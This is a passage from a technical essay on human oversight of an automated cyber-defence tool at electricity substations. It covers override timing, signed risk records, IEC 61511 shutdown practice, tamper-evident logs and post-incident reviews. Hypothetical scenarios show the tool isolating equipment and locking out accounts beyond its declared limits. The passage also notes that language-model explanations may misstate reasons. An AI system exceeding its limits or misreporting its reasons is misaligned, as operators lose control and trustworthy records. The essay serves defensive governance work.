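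Suppose the distributor allows five minutes for a response (all numbers here are invented). During office hours, the channel works 99% of the time, a qualified engineer is reachable 98% of the time, and a reachable engineer responds within five minutes 95% of the time. If these are independent, the probability of a timely response is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 92%. At night, the engineer is reachable 90% of the time and responds within the limit 70% of the time, so the probability falls to 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.70, or about 62%. If the distributor runs nearly all its drills during the day, its records will show a success rate of about 92%, but the true figure is usually much lower because most of the week is outside office hours.

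This measure is much better than a policy document that promises "human oversight", but it doesn't show whether the person makes the right decision. If the night engineer recognises 90% of false alarms, the chance of stopping a mistaken action in time is about 0.62 × 0.90, or 56%. Acknowledgement records are particularly weak evidence of good judgement, since the operators in *Managing the unexpected* acknowledged more alarms in the complex scenario but handled it no better.

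An owner can also improve the score by lengthening the time limit. Allowing thirty minutes instead of five would make an override far more likely to count as timely, but it wouldn't shorten the wait for someone stuck in a lift. The owner should base the limit on how quickly the action does harm. If an attack disables the telephones and the override channel together, their failures are not independent, so the distributor can't multiply the probabilities.

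Finally, a probability for one request is a poor guide to what happens when many arrive at once. If all 50 substations send requests to the same engineer at the same time and each decision takes 142 seconds, the last substation will wait almost two hours.

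## Recording the decision and reviewing it after an event

Whoever accepts the risk of the substation's tool relies on other people's estimates of how often it will be wrong, how quickly an engineer will respond and whom a mistake will hurt. If those estimates are written down, the risk owner can challenge them before signing, and a reviewer can later find out which one was wrong.

### What the risk owner should see before signing

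The record should describe the action, the harm it may do and to whom, the threshold in plain words, the evidence, the alternatives, an expiry date and the events that reopen the decision. This example covers isolating the control gateway and uses invented values. Opening the breaker would need a separate record.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | The tool may disconnect the control gateway without asking anyone. After an hour it lets readings through, but no commands until a person decides. |
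| Harm | The electricity normally stays on. If a fault cuts it off during an isolation, a crew must restore it by hand, which adds about 40 minutes. |
| Who bears it | 20,000 residents, a hospital and 14 customers who use medical equipment at home |
| Threshold | One alarm that scores 80 or more. Each substation should expect about 11 isolations a year, 10 of them mistaken. |
| Evidence | Three months in monitor mode at ten substations produced 27 alarms, none of them a real attack. The attack rate is the security team's estimate. |
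| Alternatives | Alert staff only. Or ask an engineer first, which would prevent nine in ten mistakes but probably give less protection overall. |
| Versions | Detection model 4.2, operating limits version 3 |
| Expiry | Three months after signing |
| Reopened by | A new detection model, a customer who can't manage a longer outage, fewer than five repair crews, or more than five mistaken isolations at one site in three months |
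| Accepted by | The chief operating officer, with the date |

The threshold entry contains the same estimate as "p = 9%", but an executive can more easily see what it implies. One real attack a year at each substation means 50 a year across the distributor's 50 sites. An executive who has never heard of any should ask where that figure came from.

The evidence entry gives a second reason to doubt the security team's estimate. If one alarm in 11 were real, as the team estimated, the chance of 27 false alarms in a row would be only about 8%. If one in 50 were real, the lowest rate that justifies isolation, the chance would be about 58%. The team's estimate may well be too high, although isolation could still be worthwhile.

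The record therefore expires after three months. By then the 50 substations should have produced about 140 alarms. One substation would take more than twelve years to produce that many. If none of those alarms is real, the true share of real alarms is probably below one in 50, and the tool should go back to alerting staff.

### How a signature becomes a formality

Derbyshire, a safety engineer, complains in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means* (2016) that companies too often write the documents behind industrial safety shutdowns like reports, full of irrelevant material. In his example, a technician who has to test a shutdown must get through 25 pages of project history and references to reach the technical details, and so is much less likely to keep using the document. This is one assessor's experience, not a survey, but an executive with ten minutes to read a 60-page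 file before a meeting will probably react the same way.

Templates can cause the same problem. On a podcast from the consultancy Kenexis, Ed Marszal argues against filling in the same blanks for every shutdown, and would put environmental requirements in one company-wide document. The distributor could likewise describe the tool once and limit each substation's record to what differs there, such as the customers and the crew's travel time. Otherwise someone will copy the first substation's entries into the records for the other 49.

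The risk owner should see a draft before the distributor buys anything, because refusing will be expensive and embarrassing if the supplier has already installed the tool and the project manager needs a signature by Friday. At renewal, staff should put the actual number of isolations beside the earlier estimate, because an owner who sees only last year's text with a new date has no new information for reconsidering the decision.

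### How industry specifies an automatic shutdown

Chemical plants and refineries also let equipment stop a process without human approval. For example, a sensor measures pressure, and a controller closes a valve if the pressure passes a set limit, called a trip point. IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the process industry's standard for these systems. The first edition, IEC (2003), lists what the specification for such a shutdown, or trip, must contain. Much of the list applies to the substation.

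| Required for an industrial trip | Equivalent for the gateway |
|---|---|
| Each measurement and its trip point | The score of 80, and how many isolations to expect |
| The safe state | Gateway disconnected, protection messages still flowing |
| The highest acceptable rate of spurious (needless) trips | Five mistaken isolations in three months |
| Dangerous combinations of outputs | Six or more gateways isolated at once |
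| The plant's modes of operation | Normal running, planned work, emergency repairs |
| Manual shutdown and reset | How staff isolate the gateway themselves, and who may reconnect it |
| Bypasses and how to clear them | The wall switch that crews use, and any exemptions |
| A feasible repair time, including travel | 40 minutes for a crew to arrive |

The spurious trip rate is especially useful because it requires the owner to decide in advance how many needless shutdowns are acceptable. Owners may overlook the combinations, which Marszal says most hazard analyses leave out.

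The concept of a safe state is harder to transfer from industrial plants. Closing a fuel valve usually makes a plant safer, whereas cutting power may endanger someone on a ventilator. Even in a plant, a complete shutdown isn't always best. Kenexis gives the example of a reactor where isolating the oxygen is better than tripping the whole unit.

IEC requires the equipment to stay in its safe state until someone starts a reset, unless the specification directs otherwise. Under its limits, the gateway instead restores readings after an hour, so the record should explain that a control room without readings is also dangerous.

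According to Derbyshire, the 2016 second edition made it mandatory to write clearly. It also requires a time limit on any bypass and other measures to keep the process safe during the bypass. The distributor could treat an exemption for a troublesome gateway as a bypass, with an end date and extra monitoring.

### Reading a cause-and-effect chart

Engineers often summarise trips in a chart with conditions down one side and actions along the top. A mark where a row and column cross shows that the condition triggers the action. According to IEC's *Cause and effect matrix* (2018), a standard for these charts, process engineers and plant operators often find detailed logic diagrams too complex but can use a chart with little prior knowledge. A risk owner could use one too.

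| Condition | Alert the control room | Isolate the gateway | Ask before isolating | Let readings through | Ask to open the breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm of 80 or more, up-to-date schedule shows no work, fewer than five sites isolated | X | X | | | |
| Alarm of 80 or more, schedule lists work or is out of date | X | | | | |
| Alarm of 80 or more, five sites already isolated | X | | | | |
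| Alarm of 80 or more, wall switch on | X | | X | | |
| One hour since isolation | X | | | X | |
| All the breaker conditions met | X | | | | X |

An executive can see from the chart in a few seconds that the tool never opens the breaker by itself. During an emergency repair, however, the schedule may show no work while the wall switch is on, so the first and fourth rows both apply. The distributor needs a rule that the stricter row takes precedence.

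These charts usually aren't designed to show sequences, so programmers would need a fuller description of what happens after the first hour. Companies also tend to recreate the chart in different formats for engineers, programmers and operators, which introduces copying errors. Someone should check the tool's configuration against the chart the risk owner signed.

### What carries over to software that learns or chooses

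A threat score can change its meaning with each update, unlike a pressure reading. The marks in the chart also mean less with agentic defence, because an X under "isolate the gateway" shows only that the tool may isolate it.

In 2003, the IEC was wary of shutdown controllers that used artificial intelligence or reconfigured themselves while running. Some companies wanted to use general-purpose controllers for shutdowns because these had a good record elsewhere. For shutdowns at the second of four reliability levels, an assessor had to confirm, among other things, that the controller had neither feature.

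Guidance on AI came slowly. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, a German commission on safety standards, noted that the parent standard, IEC 61508, contained no usable information on AI. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence* (2024) covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. A related ISO/IEC document of worked examples, *Artificial Intelligence*, was still a draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

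Conventional protection around an AI system suits the substation better, because the distributor can specify and test it like a trip. Ghanem recommends making the shield, which blocks forbidden actions, simpler, more transparent and more conservative than the learned policy. "Never isolate a sixth gateway" is one such rule. He would also define each permitted action by its equipment, benefit, side effects, approval, maximum duration, rollback and log entries. Thirty minutes of extra logging on a named gateway is specific enough to define this way, unlike "block suspicious traffic".

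A learned detector is harder to test than a pressure trip. A technician can test a pressure trip by raising the pressure to the trip point and watching whether the valve closes. A learned detector has no single trip point, so engineers have to test it on many days of harmless activity and on simulated attacks, and the result is an error rate instead of a pass. IEC 61511 calls for full testing after any change to a trip's logic, except where a review and partial tests show that staff made the change correctly. That exception is difficult to justify for a new detection model, which may respond differently to almost any input.

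### Changes that make the record false

Suppose an update makes the tool flag 5% of harmless events instead of 1%. Out of 100,000 events, it would raise 4,995 false alarms and 99 real ones, so 1.9% of alarms would be real, just below the 2% that justifies isolation. Each gateway would go offline about 51 times a year instead of 11, but the screen would still show a threshold of 80 and the signature wouldn't have expired.

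A new customer can make the record wrong even if the software hasn't changed. For example, a longer outage becomes more dangerous if a care home without a generator opens on the line. If that raised the harm of isolating the gateway from 2 points to 10, the threshold would rise to 10%, slightly above the 9% the executive relied on. The staff who connect new customers would know about the care home, but security staff might not. The connection form should therefore include a question that prompts staff to review the record.

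A note in the first edition of IEC 61511 comes close to this by advising owners to review how changes in the process, other equipment or operating conditions affect how often and in what circumstances the plant needs the shutdown. It doesn't mention changes in who a shutdown would harm, so the distributor has to add that question itself.

The record may also become inaccurate even if nobody changes anything, because AI models of an industrial process can drift over time, as CISA and ASD's ACSC warn. An expiry date gives the owner a chance to notice this.

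Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), expects change control for industrial safety systems, which means that someone checks and approves each change before it takes effect. Its guidance for inspectors includes control over who can access software functions. Derbyshire explains that the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires companies that choose a device for its past performance to record its revision number. If the device changes, they have to justify relying on the old evidence. The gateway's record names the detection model for the same reason.

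Reopening the record for every update would delay urgent protection. Engineers could instead approve a new version themselves if, when tested on recorded traffic, it keeps isolations within the range signed off in the record. Until then, the tool should only send alerts.

### The logs needed to reconstruct an action

A reviewer needs to know what the tool detected, what it knew about the site and what the equipment did.

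| Question | What the log should contain |
|---|---|
| What did the tool detect? | The original alerts and readings, with times |
| What did it know about the site? | The maintenance schedule and when it arrived, the position of the wall switch |
| Why did it choose this action? | Model and rule versions, the score, the other actions it considered |
| Who allowed it? | The limits in force, the safety checks, any approval |
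| What did it do? | Commands sent, and the gateway's own record of what it carried out |
| How did it end? | Overrides, rollback, the time when service returned |

Most of these entries come from lists by Kang and colleagues and by Ghanem. The gateway's own record guards against the fault seen in the CAGE 4 simulator, where orders disappeared without an error message. The log should also include alarms the tool didn't act on, so that the reviewer can see when it wrongly failed to act as well as when it acted wrongly.

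The tool must not be able to rewrite its own log, because an intruder who controls the tool could then hide the evidence. For high-impact systems, Kang and colleagues recommend sending the log over a one-way connection to separate storage. They also check for a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that altering an old entry breaks every later link.

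In 2023, Lohn and colleagues also wanted systems to save the reasons for each decision. These reasons are useful, but a language model's explanation may not accurately describe why it chose an action. The saved inputs and software versions are better evidence because an investigator can use them to rerun the decision, though a model whose choices vary by chance may give a different answer.

Kang and colleagues measure completeness as the share of required items available after an incident, and their example audit passes at 95%. If the list has 20 items, a log with one missing still passes. In the earlier contractor example, the missing item could be the age of the maintenance schedule, which caused the mistake. It would be safer to name a few items that must always be present.

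### SecODD's table of role, authority, duty and evidence

A complete log shows what happened but not who should have prevented it. SecODD, the framework from Kang and colleagues, records a role, an authority, a duty and the evidence for each participant. This is a simplified version of their three examples.

| Role | Authority | Duty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation using the tool (security centre supervisor) | Make a person take over, halt the tool, suspend its authority | Write the limits, approve high-impact actions, rehearse override and rollback | Versions of the limits, response times, drill and halt records |
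| Supplier | Send urgent updates, warn of drift, withdraw old playbooks | Test the tool within its limits, disclose weaknesses, meet update deadlines | Software versions, update records, test reports |
| Outside monitoring company | Trigger an incident report, hold actions that await approval | Monitor as agreed, preserve data, help investigators | Escalation log, performance reports, evidence handed over |

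After an incident, reviewers go through the rows to find which safeguard failed and who could have prevented or detected the failure. The method is sensible because reviewers can immediately see where someone had a duty without the authority to carry it out. For example, if the monitoring company must stop bad actions but has no authority to hold them, the fault lies in the contract.

The first row combines the organisation with the supervisor on duty. A review could therefore overlook an executive who signed a reckless limit and focus on the supervisor who followed it, much as the managers at Three Mile Island received less attention than the operators. The distributor should give the risk owner a separate row, with the signed record as evidence.

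### Seven conditions for due care

Kang and colleagues also set seven conditions for showing that an organisation took proper care. They call the set a Mitigation Safe Harbor, and a system qualifies only if it meets all seven:

1. The organisation has declared its operating limits and forbidden actions, with version numbers.
2. People authorise high-impact actions in advance and review them within a set time.
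3. Independent testers have attacked the tool, and it has run within its declared limits without being able to act.
4. The logs reveal tampering.
5. Staff install safety-critical updates by the supplier's deadline.
6. More than one override channel works, and staff rehearse override and rollback on a published schedule.
7. The organisation reports incidents to the relevant registry within 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

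The term "safe harbour" could mislead a board, because a legal safe harbour usually protects those who meet its terms. Kang and colleagues state that they aren't proposing automatic legal immunity or a statutory safe harbour. The conditions are a way to organise evidence, and a court could still find a distributor that meets them liable.

The fifth condition may conflict with change control if the supplier's deadline is shorter than the time engineers need for testing. Setting the tool to only send alerts during the tests would satisfy both.

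None of the seven conditions requires the accepted harm to be reasonable. A distributor could declare that one alarm is enough to cut off a hospital, log the action perfectly, report it on time and still meet all seven. The conditions therefore need to be used together with the risk record, which includes an estimate of who would be hurt.

Kang and colleagues combine the results of a review into a score for how strongly accountability falls on the organisation using the tool:

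L = α × (1 if the action was outside the limits) + β × (1 − P_int) + γ × (1 if a condition failed)

P_int is the chance of a qualified override in time, and whoever sets the policy chooses the weights α, β and γ. If every weight is 1, the substation's night-time P_int is 0.62 and no condition failed, an action within the limits scores 0.38 and one outside them scores 1.38. The score isn't meant for calculating damages. Perversely, an organisation can lower it by declaring broader limits, so that fewer actions fall outside them.

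### A file migration mistaken for ransomware

In the first scenario, the tool isolates a server during an approved file migration that nobody had entered in its limits. In their review, Kang and colleagues hold the organisation responsible for failing to pass on information about the migration. They also question whether the supplier had tested for drift and whether the infrastructure provider delivered logs good enough to serve as evidence. The question about the logs is puzzling because the scenario passes the evidence test, but apparently a log can be complete enough to pass and still leave doubts about how it was delivered.

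They would limit the tool to advice when information about changes is missing, and would also require two independent signs of ransomware before it contains anything. The second requirement may not help, because a migration can rename thousands of files and cause a burst of disk activity, which would look like two signs.

A third remedy is to suspend the tool's authority after repeated false alarms on the same class of important equipment. At the substation, where ten of every 11 isolations are mistaken, this rule would suspend its authority within months even if everything went as the risk owner expected. The distributor should instead compare the number of mistaken isolations with the number in the signed record.

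### A mass lockout

In the second scenario, a badly configured tool that protects user accounts may revoke credentials across a whole organisation. Many accounts require a temporary code that a phone or key fob calculates from the current time. During maintenance the clocks drift apart, so valid codes stop working. The tool detects a burst of failed logins, classifies it as an attack using stolen passwords, and locks everybody out.

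The action was outside the declared limits, and the tool alerted a person only after the lockout. The reviewers also find that nobody had entered the maintenance into the tool or tested how it responded to clock drift, and that nothing capped the number of accounts it could lock at once. The tool is no longer authorised to take high-impact actions on its own. The security supervisor and the manager responsible for accounts must both approve any such action on accounts, and the tool can't act on accounts while the clocks disagree.

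Kang and colleagues suggest milder responses, such as slowing login attempts, blocking particular sources or asking for an extra login check. The extra check would also fail if it relied on the same clocks.

Two further lessons from the lockout apply to the substation. If the tool revokes the control engineer's account, the engineer can't log in to reverse the action, so the distributor needs an emergency account that the tool can't revoke. Clock drift would put log entries in the wrong order, and a reviewer might conclude that an approval came before an action when it came after.

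### The review after an event

Restoring service comes first. At the substation, that means restoring the control room's readings, then deciding whether commands can safely resume. Restarting the gateway may erase traces of an intruder, so staff should copy its memory first if that takes a few minutes and nobody is in danger. If a patient is waiting for power, they should restart it even if evidence is lost. Storing logs separately reduces that loss.

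The reviewers then compare the action with the limits the risk owner signed, even if people remember those limits differently or someone has since corrected them.

| | Action was justified | Action did needless harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Within the signed limits** | Check that the harm matched the estimate | The risk owner reconsiders the limits |
| **Outside the signed limits** | Find out why the limits failed, despite the good result | Suspend the tool's authority and investigate |

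On Tuesday, the missing schedule led the tool to isolate the gateway while a contractor was working. The action was within the limits but did needless harm. Blaming the tool or the contractor would leave the faulty wording in place. A forbidden action that stopped an intruder, the lower-left box, is easy to neglect because nobody complains about it, but the same fault could cut off a hospital next time.

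For industrial trips, IEC requires staff to analyse every difference between expected and actual behaviour, including the cause of each false trip. The distributor should do the same, but one mistaken isolation doesn't mean that the threshold is wrong, since the record includes a forecast of ten a year per site. If mistakes occur at random, about two of the 50 sites would have more than five in a given quarter by chance, so exceeding five should prompt a review but not an automatic penalty. The tool should lose its authority immediately after an action outside the limits, a failed rollback or harm much worse than described in the record.

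The report to the board should explain who lost what, whether the action was within the limits, which estimate was wrong and what has changed. The regulator may need a similar account by a legal deadline. An early report should separate what staff know from what they suspect, because first explanations of an incident are often wrong.

Finally, the risk owner changes the setting, withdraws the tool's authority or signs the decision again with better estimates. An engineer who switches the tool back on under the old record has accepted the risk without the owner's approval.

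The board shouldn't wait for an incident before reviewing its decision. According to Derbyshire, until 2016 IEC 61511 required a formal safety assessment only before hazardous material entered a plant. The second edition also requires periodic assessments during operation.

### What a board could read each quarter

Yazdinejad and colleagues propose measuring how often a tool hands over to a person unnecessarily, how often it fails to hand over when it should, and how completely reviewers can reconstruct its actions. Ghanem adds measures of successful rollbacks and broken safety rules. A board could combine some of these measures with figures from the risk records.

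| Measure | What it can hide |
|---|---|
| Mistaken isolations at each site, beside the signed estimate | Staff may have exempted the gateway to stop the mistakes |
| Longest interruption to service | A shorter one may have hurt a patient more |
| Attacks that the tool missed | Nobody can count the attacks that nobody has found |
| Times when the tool should have asked a person but didn't | Reviewers may have examined only the cases that ended badly |
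| Actions outside the signed limits | The limits may be so broad that nothing falls outside them |
| Successful rollbacks | Most may have been daytime drills at easy sites |
| Actions with a complete log | The missing item may be the one that matters |
| Exemptions and bypasses, with their age | A crew may have unplugged something without recording it |
| Records that have expired or need reopening | Nobody may have reported the change that made a record false |

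An average restoration time can hide a long outage. If 49 substations restore service in ten minutes and one takes eight hours, the average is about 19 minutes, which looks harmless. The board should see the worst case and who was affected.

Directors could also ask for the full file on one isolation each quarter, chosen at random from all isolations, including those that caused no complaints. They could then compare the signed record with the log themselves and ask the risk owner about any difference.
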